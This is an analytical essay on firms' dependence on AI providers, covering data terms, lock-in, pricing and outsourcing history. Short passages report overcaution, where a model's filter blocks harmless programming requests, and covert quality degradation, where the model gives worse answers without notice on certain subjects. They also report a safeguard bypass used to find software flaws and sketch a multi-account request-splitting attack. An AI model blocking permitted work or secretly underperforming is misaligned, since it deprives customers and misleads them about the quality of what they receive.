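PPC Land notes that Nadella neither measures how much value passes to providers nor cites research that does. Microsoft stands to gain from his advice, as it does from his June essay. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, points out that Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud environment and model-switching software Nadella recommends. Nadella quotes Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, who made a similar case on CNBC. Palantir sells software that lets firms use models without exposing their know-how. David Sacks, formerly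 the White House's AI and crypto czar, called Karp "exactly right" and described OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly.

### What the contracts allow

The two companies' terms are close to each other, and both treat businesses very differently from consumers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on business customers' prompts and answers | Not by default | Only if the customer opts in |
| Trains on consumers' chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
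| Keeps business data | Usually 30 days for software that calls its models directly; until deletion for ChatGPT business chats | At least 30 days for its most capable models, with temporary exceptions |
| Lets customers train competing models on its outputs | No, with some exceptions | No, unless it approves |

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means the customer's prompts and the model's answers, and the customer owns the answers. OpenAI makes a similar promise by default. OpenAI has a 30-day retention limit, but ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists exceptions for legal requirements and the prevention of harm. The owners of OpenAI's largest business accounts can set their own retention period for chats, with a minimum of 90 days.

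Anthropic and OpenAI train on data from consumer accounts by default. An employee who pastes a client's contract into her personal account may therefore give them training data that her employer's account would have protected. Some employees use tools their employer has never adopted, so this is probably one of the easiest ways for a firm's know-how to leak.

Business customers can also choose to share data. Anthropic may use any feedback they send about the service, and a customer who explains how to fix a bad answer supplies the kind of correction Nadella has in mind. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a programme in which customers agree to let the company train on their data.

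OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata, meaning information about how customers use their services. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI says it uses metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says its metadata is aggregated and anonymised. Tom's Hardware adds that the metadata isn't used to train models, but that details of what it contains are hard to find. A provider could still learn from it which tasks customers increasingly hand to AI, and so which of those customers' markets might be worth entering.

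A customer has limited remedies if Anthropic breaks its promise not to train on the customer's data. Anthropic's terms generally limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits altogether. A firm that paid $200,000 a year and lost $5 million of business through a leak could recover at most $200,000, unless a court set the limit aside. It could also ask a court to order Anthropic to stop the misuse. Anthropic can change the terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Its reputation probably protects customers better than the damages do, because a provider caught breaking such a promise would risk losing many of its business customers.

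Many firms use a model through another company's software, which adds that company's terms to the model provider's. In July 2026, the marketing-software company HubSpot withdrew new terms four days after publishing them, PPC Land reports. Customers had asked how a setting that let HubSpot train its models on their data related to a feature that pooled their account data into a shared commercial dataset.

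### Anthropic starts keeping prompts

Some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider did not store their prompts and answers. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its newest models when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It now keeps prompts and answers from those models for at least 30 days, and longer if it is investigating misuse or the law requires it. Anthropic says the change affected only organisations that had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to the current Fable 5.2, while customers who qualify for zero retention can keep it on older models.

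Anthropic says it wanted customers' data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker could use one account to ask which software a hospital runs, another to ask how to find a flaw in that software, and a third to request code that exploits it. A filter that checked each request separately and kept no record of it might pass all three. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company denies that it wanted the data for training and says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission.

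Some customers remained worried. The day after Fable 5 was released, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). In September, Tom's Hardware relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia, Palantir and other companies had limited which advanced models employees could use, and for which tasks, because they feared that providers would train on their intellectual property.

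These restrictions suggest that customers fear their know-how will leak, but they don't show that any has. Nvidia and Palantir would also gain if more firms ran models under their own control, since Nvidia sells the chips and Palantir sells the software for it. Still, customers had some reason to worry, because they learned that a provider could withdraw a data protection from its best models, leaving them to choose between the protection and those models.

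The providers then started competing on privacy. On 19 August, OpenAI said it was testing a system that would detect misuse while preserving zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers behind it. Anthropic later announced customers would be able to store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review the alerts. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable after all.

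Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. These customers got much of what they wanted within months, so at least the biggest ones still had considerable bargaining power. A small law firm could hardly have won the same concession alone, though it may benefit from it.

### Do customers pay twice?

For a customer to pay a second time, its know-how has to reach someone who can use it, and the customer has to lose by this. If *q* is the chance that the know-how gets out and *L* is what the customer would then lose, the expected cost is

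*q* × *L*

Suppose a consultancy pays an AI provider $1 million a year and would lose $5 million if rivals learned its pricing method. If it estimates a 2% chance that the method will leak, its expected loss is $100,000, a tenth of its annual fee. A firm that uses AI to write routine letters would lose almost nothing if its method leaked, because its rivals already know how to write them.

Even if a provider did train on everyone's corrections, some customers would benefit. An average insurer would give up a little know-how and get a model that had learned from the best insurers. The best insurers would give up more know-how than the others and learn less from the model. Nadella's warning therefore applies much more to firms with unusual expertise than to the typical customer.

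Providers openly train on public material, consumers' chats and data from businesses that opt in. Some companies fear that providers also train secretly on business customers' data, but Nadella's essay names no case of this, and the reports about Nvidia and Palantir describe companies acting on suspicion. The evidence that know-how passes into providers' models is therefore strong for whole professions, whose members publish, use consumer chatbots and sell their expertise, but weak for an individual firm that uses a business account and stops its staff from using personal ones.

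### Private versions of a model

A firm can also put its know-how into a model without sharing that know-how with the provider's other customers. In fine-tuning, the firm trains an existing model further on its own examples, such as old contracts paired with its lawyers' revisions. The new weights reflect the firm's habits. Anthropic treats these examples as Customer Content, so it may use them for the firm's own version of the model but not to improve anyone else's.

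Nadella has recommended something similar. In an interview with Latent Space (2026), he described companies building specialist models from records of their work and private tests of quality, one defence that firms might adopt.

The firm pays for the training, and the provider earns a fee but gains no right to the know-how. However, a firm that fine-tunes a model through the provider's service may be unable to take the new weights elsewhere. It keeps its training examples, but to switch providers it would have to repeat the training on another model. If the firm fine-tunes an open-weight model instead, it can keep both the examples and the new weights.

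The lawyers whose revisions trained the model are in a weaker position than their firm. The firm can reuse their judgment after they leave, and may have less reason to let them make decisions while they still work there.

### From the person on the spot to the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because planners can't gather all the knowledge they need. He thought the person on the spot should decide, since much of that knowledge is local, fleeting or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens this argument because it turns tacit local knowledge into data that people can copy and send elsewhere, and lets headquarters process much more of that data.

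Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might, for example, run cafés in a chain. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. Each of the three parties gets a share of the profit equal to the average amount it adds by joining the business, taken over the six possible orders of joining.

- In three of the six orders, the manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone.
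- In one, she joins headquarters before the other manager does.
- In two, she joins last and completes the business.

Let *v* be what a little more effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies *v* by *λ*. If she owns her café, she can produce a fraction *α* of *v* without headquarters. Her reward for the extra effort, leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, is

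headquarters owns the cafés: *λv*/6

she owns her café: *v*/6 + *αv*/2

The manager's reward is larger under central ownership if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. If she could produce a fifth of *v* alone, for instance, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. When the condition holds, central ownership is better for the business as a whole, because headquarters also has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés.

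This comparison applies only if headquarters can acquire what the managers know. As long as the other manager's knowledge stays in his head, owning his café adds nothing to what headquarters and the first manager can do together, so *λ* is effectively 1. Each manager should then own their own café, as Hayek would have expected. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership can be the better arrangement.

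Headquarters must also be able to process all that knowledge. If there are *N* similar cafés and it can handle *K* of them at once, central ownership is better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 50 cafés and *α* at 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort about sixfold if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only by about 1.2 if it can handle all 50.

The manager can fall back on her café when she negotiates with headquarters. If headquarters owns the café and can copy what she knows, she has little to fall back on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people in this position may invest less in their skills, which would add to the deskilling caused by lack of practice.

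Their real examples mostly predate generative AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan", its co-founder said. The four largest American retailers' share of their sector rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. These cases show that information technology can help centralise decisions, but large chains also had other advantages, such as buying in bulk.

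In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also flow outward from the centre. He argues that a franchise's headquarters has plenty of tacit knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, while the local manager often follows a manual. AI might give the manager the skills of headquarters and let her set up on her own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility, but expect the need for coordination to favour the centre where decisions depend heavily on one another.

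Both sides are writing about headquarters and local managers, whereas a provider's customers are independent firms. A provider could end up in the position of headquarters if it could pool what thousands of customers know. Customers' know-how used to be protected because it was tacit and hard to copy. It has become easier to copy, but contracts now provide some of that protection, since business customers can still refuse to let a provider pool what they know. Goldfarb adds that providers will find it harder to centralise power if several models compete and open models remain available.

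### Providers forbid customers to copy them

Providers train their models on public work but restrict customers from using those models to develop competing ones. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or train competing AI models without its approval. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* similarly bans using outputs to develop competing models, apart from a "Permitted Exception". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which appear to be an earlier version of that agreement, allowed customers to fine-tune OpenAI's own models and to train models that classify data, provided they kept the classification models in-house.

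AI providers object mainly to distillation, in which a rival sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. They say this lets the rival copy expensive research at a fraction of the cost, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

In effect, providers have Arrow's original problem. They can't sell a model's answers without showing them to buyers, and buyers can use those answers to help build a substitute. A ban on distillation, which means training another model on those answers, protects a provider roughly as a patent protects a chemist.

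Nadella calls it "ironic" that companies train on public data under fair use, then restrict distillation and reserve the right to learn from their customers. He is right about the restrictions on distillation, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms for business customers don't support his claim about learning from customers. Providers can answer that their customers agreed to the ban on distillation, but that defence is awkward because most of the people whose public work trained the models never agreed to that use.

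The ban could affect ordinary customers as well as rival AI companies. A law firm owns the drafts a model writes for it and the corrections its lawyers make. If it wants to train its own contract-review model on them, it has to work out whether that model would compete with the provider's product. The finished contracts mix the model's words with the lawyers', so the firm may struggle to separate out the text it can safely use. Nadella wants customers to have an explicit right to train on such outputs.

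The bans on distillation are aimed mainly at Chinese companies, according to The Decoder's *Nadella calls out AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic for banning distillation*. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

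Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, so providers depend on their contracts and on catching offenders to stop it. If they fail, the know-how they have gathered from writers, experts and consumers will spread to rival models, including open-weight ones, and this would limit what the providers can charge for it.

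## How a firm comes to depend on its AI provider

A firm can depend on AI in general or on one provider in particular. An insurer that has dismissed its claims adjusters depends on AI in general, because nobody on its staff could take the work back, but it can still buy from any provider. A software company with excellent programmers may instead depend on one provider, because it has built its tools around that provider's model and would have to rebuild them to use another.

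Firms come to depend on AI in general when they dismiss the people who did the work, when they stop training new ones, or when the remaining staff can no longer tell good work from bad. In the last case, the firm will struggle to rebuild its team because nobody there can judge the applicants.

Dependence on one provider builds up in a firm's software, files and habits. Staff adjust their prompts by trial and error until a particular model gives good answers, and the same prompts may work less well on another. They also learn where that model tends to go wrong, and have to learn this again with a new one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists prompt collections and in-house tests tuned to one model, as well as connections to other software, among the costs of switching. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds stored memory, the information an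 AI service has kept from a customer's earlier work, which can be expensive to export. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software, removes some but not all of the cost of switching.

### The highest price a provider can charge

In the law firm's case, the provider could charge up to the rival's price plus the yearly cost of switching. A more general formula also includes the cost of taking the work back. For any customer firm, let *r* be the rival's yearly price and *S* the one-off cost of switching. Let *h* be the yearly cost of doing the work in-house and *B* the one-off cost of rebuilding the team. If the firm spreads one-off costs over *n* years and the work is worth *v* a year to it, the highest yearly price its provider can charge is the smallest of

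*r* + *S*/*n*,  *h* + *B*/*n*  and  *v*

Suppose the rival charges $2 million a year, and switching to it has a one-time cost of $4 million. Doing the work in-house costs $10 million a year, plus a one-time $12 million to rebuild the team. The firm plans over four years, and the work is worth at least $13 million a year. With the one-time costs spread over four years, moving to the rival costs 2 + 4/4 = $3 million a year, and taking the work back costs 10 + 12/4 = $13 million a year. If the firm had kept its team on other duties, ready to return, taking the work back would cost $10 million a year.

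| Highest yearly price | Team kept | Team dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Rival available | $3 million | $3 million |
| No rival | $10 million | $13 million |

As with the law firm, losing the team raises the price only when the AI provider has no rival. In this case, the price rises by up to $3 million a year.

Competition can also fail to hold down the price while the rival stays in business. If the rival raised its price to $11 million, the firm without a team could pay up to $12 million, while the firm with one would still pay no more than $10 million. Very high switching costs would also expose the firm without a team to a higher price than the firm with one, but only if they exceeded $32 million, eight times the figure assumed in this example.

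Keeping the team ready is therefore a form of insurance. If the firm thinks there is a 10% chance in any year that it will have no rival provider to turn to, the team saves it an average of $300,000 a year, and it shouldn't pay more than that to keep the team just to get a better price. A firm that expects competition to last can rationally let its experts go.

### Most large customers use several models

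Many firms already buy from more than one provider. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 very large companies and found that 81% were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and their sample was not random. In a poll of 600 chief information officers for Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, 81% expected to rely on at least two model providers in 2026.

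Spending records from the American customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, show much the same. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that paid Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor.

Ramp concluded in *Anthropic's breakout month* that firms were adding Anthropic as a second provider and keeping OpenAI. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and each company lost about 4% of its business customers a month. If firms had been leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI's cancellations should have been higher. Still, at 4% a month, either company would lose nearly 40% of its current business customers within a year if every customer were equally likely to leave.

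Okta, whose software manages employees' logins at more than 20,000 organisations, also found that most of its customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. But Okta counts Microsoft as a platform, and according to BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), Microsoft has the right to build OpenAI's models into its products. A firm with Microsoft 365 and ChatGPT may therefore have two suppliers but only one source of models.

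A firm can also use several models without being able to replace any of them. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in customer support and general chatbots, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. A bank that uses one for its call centre and the other for its code has never tested a substitute for either. It has at least negotiated contracts and completed security reviews with both, so it can switch more easily than a firm with one provider. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, commonly used several models at once. Fradkin takes this as a sign that models differ enough for providers to keep some power over prices.

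### How hard it is to move

Many firms have to change models because providers retire old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that has had to move its products to a new model roughly every 12 months. A good model can do badly with prompts written for another, so the company's engineers have to rewrite the prompts and test them together with the new model. They also have to check the model's speed, cost and availability in each region. The company has turned this into a standard procedure, which suggests that the work is tedious but manageable.

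These forced moves reduce the extra cost of leaving a provider, so a provider that often retires its models gives customers regular occasions to consider a rival. If the firm in the example had to spend $3 million to move to its provider's next model, switching to the rival for $4 million would cost only $1 million more than staying. The highest price the provider could charge would then fall from $3 million to $2.25 million.

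A firm can also move the work onto its own machines. Paloniemi, Setälä and Mikkonen (2025), in *Porting an LLM based Application from ChatGPT to an On-Premise Environment*, did this with a tool that helps assess procurement bids, and hardware cost was one of their main considerations. Firms can also use open-weight models hosted by other companies, but these services are not fully interchangeable. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that the same model can differ between hosts in speed, reliability and how much text it accepts.

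Some of the evidence for high switching costs is weaker than it looks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that closed models, whose weights are not public, handled about 80% of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models, which performed about 90% as well. (The paper says closed models cost about six times as much, but these figures differ by a factor of about eight.) It treats these numbers as evidence of switching costs. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy, so many of its customers probably paid more because they wanted the better model. For a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour, an answer that saves ten minutes of debugging is worth far more than the difference in price.

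Investors disagree about how hard it would be for customers to switch providers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that firms have built Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that swapping the model would not displace it. According to PitchBook, a lead on benchmarks fades within six to 12 months, "but switching costs do not." In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic still has to make itself almost impossible to replace.

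Anthropic's prospectus is closer to Rolfes's view. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of the company's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic is trying to change this by offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Such a deal creates a non-technical switching cost, because a customer who leaves in the first year still owes money for the remaining years. A prospectus has to emphasize risks, so it may overstate how easily customers would leave, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are already captive.

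Switching may become harder as firms hand whole processes to AI agents. Wang and colleagues say that switching costs are rising, mainly because many firms still run older OpenAI models that "work well enough". But these firms could just as well be satisfied with the models as unable to switch, and a survey would show the same result in both cases.

### When AI became more expensive

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic planned to remove its best model, Fable 5, from its subscriptions and charge subscribers for it by usage. After complaints online, it postponed the change from 8 to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It then largely dropped the change. From 20 July, its $100 and $200 monthly plans included Fable 5 for up to half of a subscriber's usage limit, while people on the $20 plan still had to pay extra. The programmer Simon Willison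 attributes the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, to a lesser extent, the Chinese model Kimi 3. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026), he asks why anyone would pay $100 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

Individual subscribers can change providers in an afternoon, which favours competition. For large companies, the problem was mostly that bills grew because their staff used so much AI. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. Walmart also capped use of its internal assistant. Microsoft went furthest and announced seven models of its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said the aim was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what it pays Anthropic. Few customers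 could build their own models, and Suleyman admits that Microsoft's are months behind.

Other firms bought cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports Ramp data showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. The most capable models' share of usage dropped from about 53% to 45% between early August and September, which probably explains part of the fall in price. The 1% of customers who spend the most also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

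Customers also respond to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its standards. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slow growth largely to users disliking several of the company's models while rivals improved.

In all these cases, firms rationed AI or looked for a cheaper model. None of the accounts describes a firm that gave the work back to its own staff. This fits the example, where doing the work in-house costs several times as much as switching to a rival provider. For now, competition among providers keeps prices down, and firms' remaining ability to do the work themselves has little effect on them.

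But customers haven't yet faced a large price rise from every provider at once. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that providers still sell some AI usage below cost and predicts that this will end once Anthropic has to satisfy public shareholders. If all providers have been undercharging, they might all raise prices at the same time, and a firm that buys from three of them could avoid the increase only by using open-weight models or its own staff.

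### Three weeks without Fable 5

A firm can also lose access to a model it is willing to pay for. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to restrict access to it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a small group of trusted organisations had. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

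The government acted after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. According to the law firm Steptoe, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos urged the administration to relent. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

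The block did little damage because Fable 5 was so new. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could return to Opus 4.8, which many had presumably been using the week before. The technology advisory firm Gartner says in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* that no government had previously blocked access to a model already in use, and that most contracts with AI vendors don't provide for such a case.

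The same order would have harmed firms far more a year later, once they had redesigned their work around the model. The firm in the example gains at least $13 million a year, or about $36,000 a day, from the work it delegates. With nothing to fall back on, it would lose roughly $680,000 over 19 days without AI, even with no change in price.

Gartner advised companies to work out which tasks another model could take over and which needed the most capable model. It warned that the second group might "fail back" to humans. That is possible only if the firm still employs people who can do those tasks, and nobody seems to have counted how many firms do.

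Competition among AI providers protects a firm better from price rises than from government orders. The order of 12 June covered one company's models, so a customer could have moved to OpenAI or Google. But a future order might cover every advanced American model. A German manufacturer that used three American providers would then lose all of them at once, and could fall back only on models from elsewhere, an open-weight model it already had, or its own engineers. If the firm had lost the skills to do the work itself, it would suffer even in a fiercely competitive market.

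In a television interview in July, Nadella advised firms to keep their records, stored memory and the software that runs a model separate from the model, because "any one model can go away" (Sunil, 2026, *Nadella warns companies relying on one AI model may not survive*). Doing so would have made it easier to replace Fable 5 in June, but it would not help a firm that had lost access to every suitable model and no longer had the staff to do the work.

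### Buyers who can't judge the work

Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had trained to satisfy the government. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the customer gets a notice and an answer from the older Opus 4.8. Nadella complained to Microsoft's engineers that he had never seen a creative tool "so editorially controlled", according to *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions* (Tolomia, 2026).

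A drop in quality is harder to deal with when the customer isn't told about it. According to EMARKETER's *Microsoft CEO’s Claude Fable critique exposes the risks of AI model lock-in*, researchers found that Fable 5 gave worse answers without notice when it detected work on certain subjects, such as advanced AI research. Anthropic presented its restrictions as safety measures, and they affected few customers. But the people who caught the problem were specialists who could recognize a good answer. A firm that had delegated the same work because it lacked such specialists would probably have accepted the worse answers.

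Price comparisons protect a customer only if it can also compare quality. Suppose the firm in the example pays $3 million a year, the most its provider can charge while a rival is available, and the share of work that is usable falls by a fifth. The firm now pays the equivalent of 3/0.8 = $3.75 million for the amount of usable work it used to get for $3 million. It would be better off with the rival, but it stays because it hasn't noticed the decline. The rival can't attract the firm by doing better work, because the firm can't tell the difference.

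A firm that loses expertise can lose money even when several providers compete for its business. It could prevent this by keeping a few people who can recognise a bad contract or a wrong diagnosis, rather than the whole team. The loss can happen even if the provider intends no harm. Li and colleagues found that hosted models change over time in ways a buyer can't see from the model's name.

Trying a rival product can make up for some of the missing judgment. Wang and colleagues report that developers' ratings of how willing they were to recommend Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor, a competing tool. They had not known how much better a coding assistant could be. But programmers find out quickly whether code runs, while a badly drafted clause may do no harm until somebody sues over it years later. A law firm could therefore compare two models for months and learn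 little about which one drafts better contracts.

People relied on services they couldn't judge long before AI. Few patients can tell whether their surgeon is good, so they depend on licences, reputation and the threat of a lawsuit. AI providers also have reputations to protect, but they hold no professional licence, and Anthropic's terms generally limit damages to a year's fees. Customers without experts also benefit from customers who have them, because those experts will be the first to complain if quality slips. This works for common tasks such as programming, where thousands of skilled users would notice a decline, but less well for a specialised task that only a handful of firms delegate, especially if all of them have let their specialists go.

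## Who gained when firms outsourced or built on platforms

Long before AI, firms outsourced skilled work and depended on their suppliers for it. Most of the profit went sometimes to the supplier and sometimes to the firm that had outsourced the work.

### Offshoring: laptops and iPhones

*Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009) describes how, in the late 1980s, American computer makers began paying contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble their circuit boards. The computer makers saw little risk, because they still designed the products. But the contractors had thin margins and wanted better-paid work, so they took over the assembly of whole computers, then the buying of parts, then the detailed engineering. By 2009 the contractors designed and built almost every Windows laptop. Indian software contractors similarly moved from writing routine code to designing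 the architecture of whole systems.

Pisano and Shih use the term "industrial commons" for the engineers, suppliers and production know-how that many firms in an industry draw on and no single firm owns. When one firm outsources and cuts its costs, its rivals have to follow. Experienced people then move away, students choose other subjects, and suppliers close. A firm that later wants to bring the work back may find nobody left to hire, although managers told Pisano and Shih that they could always do so if outsourcing went badly.

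The damage can also spread to other industries. Amazon designed its Kindle 2 e-reader in California but had the screen made in Taiwan, because making it required skills from the flat-panel display industry, which had moved to Asia. General Motors had to buy the battery for its Chevy Volt in South Korea, because battery makers had followed laptop and phone manufacturing to Asia years earlier, before electric cars were a consideration.

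No single company had much reason to prevent this loss. In Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Willy C. Shih*, Shih says companies let these skills go because the skills didn't matter to them individually at the time. Firms that wait for someone else to train beginners are making the same calculation. The loss has been hard to reverse. More than a decade later, after the COVID-19 pandemic began, Shih was still calling for the United States to rebuild its manufacturing skills in an article for American Compass.

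All this seems to support the outsourcing argument, but the profits tell a different story. WIPO's *Smartphones* (2017), a chapter in a report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, breaks down the price of an iPhone 7, which sold for an average of $809. Apple kept 42% of the price, or about $340, and Chinese labour got 1%, or about $8. (The chapter also gives lower dollar amounts for Apple's share in places.)

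These figures come from Dedrick and Kraemer (2017), in *Intangible assets and value capture in global value chains*. They subtracted the cost of parts, direct labour and distribution from the price. Apple had to pay its engineers, designers and marketing staff out of what remained, so the 42% is much more than its final profit. The 1% understates what Chinese workers earned because it leaves out the wages of people who made components. Apple still took 90% of all smartphone makers' profits while selling 12% of the phones, according to estimates cited by WIPO.

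Apple gave up manufacturing but kept the design, the software, the brand and many of the shops. The assemblers learned a great deal but mostly earned low margins, so the know-how and the profit went to different firms. In 2009, Pisano and Shih called Apple an exception and wondered how long it could keep its design skills while everyone else's moved to Asia. WIPO's figures from seven years later show no sign that Apple was losing them.

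Sofi uses the iPhone figures to argue against Nadella's comparison of AI with offshoring. Apple was the customer and the factory was the supplier. If AI models become interchangeable, the companies that make them will be in the factory's position.

Windows laptop makers kept their brands and customers but still ended up much weaker than Apple. One difference is that they had never owned the software that made their machines useful.

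### The IBM PC

IBM wanted to bring out a personal computer quickly, so it bought the main parts from other companies. The machine went on sale in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system, MS-DOS, from Microsoft. Microsoft had kept the right to license MS-DOS to others, so when other manufacturers soon built computers that ran the same programs, it sold them the operating system too. According to Sofi, the computers became cheap and interchangeable and their makers undercut each other, while the money went to Microsoft for the operating system.

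Sofi calls this strategy by its usual name, "commoditize your complement". A complement is something people buy alongside a product, such as fuel for a car. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $2,000 for a working computer and the machine costs $1,200 to build. If only one company can build it, that company and the owner of the operating system must divide the remaining $800, and either can demand a large share. If ten companies build identical machines, competition pushes their price down to about $1,200. The owner of the only operating system that runs the buyer's programs can then ask for nearly all of the $800. It may charge less to sell more copies, but it no longer has to share with the manufacturers.

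IBM lost this profit even though it still knew how to write operating systems. It had written them for its large computers for decades, and in 1987 it released one for personal computers, OS/2, which it had developed with Microsoft. OS/2 failed to displace Microsoft's own systems, largely because software companies preferred to write programs for the system with the most users. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

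Smartphones complicate this lesson. Samsung and Huawei used Google's Android rather than their own operating systems, yet WIPO estimates that Samsung kept 34% of the price of its Galaxy S7, and that Huawei kept 42% of the price of its P9, the same share as Apple. Both companies made many of their own components and had brands that people would pay for. These were their most expensive phones, and their cheaper models earned much less. WIPO's estimates also leave out revenue from apps and online services, most of which went to other companies. Still, a manufacturer can do well with another company's operating system if it offers something that buyers can't easily get from its rivals.

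### Outsourced IT and consultants

Some large companies have outsourced skilled office work and later taken it back. In 2002 the bank JPMorgan Chase signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract for IBM to run much of its computing. It cancelled the contract in 2004, after merging with another bank, and took back about 4,000 people. In 2012 General Motors, which was outsourcing about 90% of its IT work, decided to do about 90% of it in-house. It hired some 3,000 people from Hewlett-Packard who were already working on its systems.

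These companies could reverse their decisions because the supplier's employees still knew how to do the work and could change employers. A firm that ends its contract with an AI provider can't hire the model, and it may find few people to hire if its competitors have also delegated the work. In this respect, delegating work to AI looks more like losing an industrial commons than like signing an ordinary IT contract.

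Governments have had more trouble with outsourced expertise. In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mazzucato and Collington argue that consultancies know less than they claim and keep the public sector from developing its own skills. The consulting industry was worth more than $900 billion in 2021, according to a review published by LSE (2024). In an interview with Green, in *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato describes a loop in which a government that stops doing a job also stops learning from it, does the job worse the next time, and so has more reason to hire consultants.

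HealthCare.gov, the American health-insurance website, crashed when it opened in 2013. More than 55 contractors and consultancies had led nearly every part of its development, Green writes, at a cost that reached $1.7 billion. Mazzucato describes consultants who start by working for free. When she advised Italy on its recovery from the pandemic, 13 people from McKinsey were in the room at one point, all unpaid by the government. She thinks firms do this to learn what a government needs and win paid contracts later. AI providers that sell below cost may similarly gain customers who later find it hard to leave.

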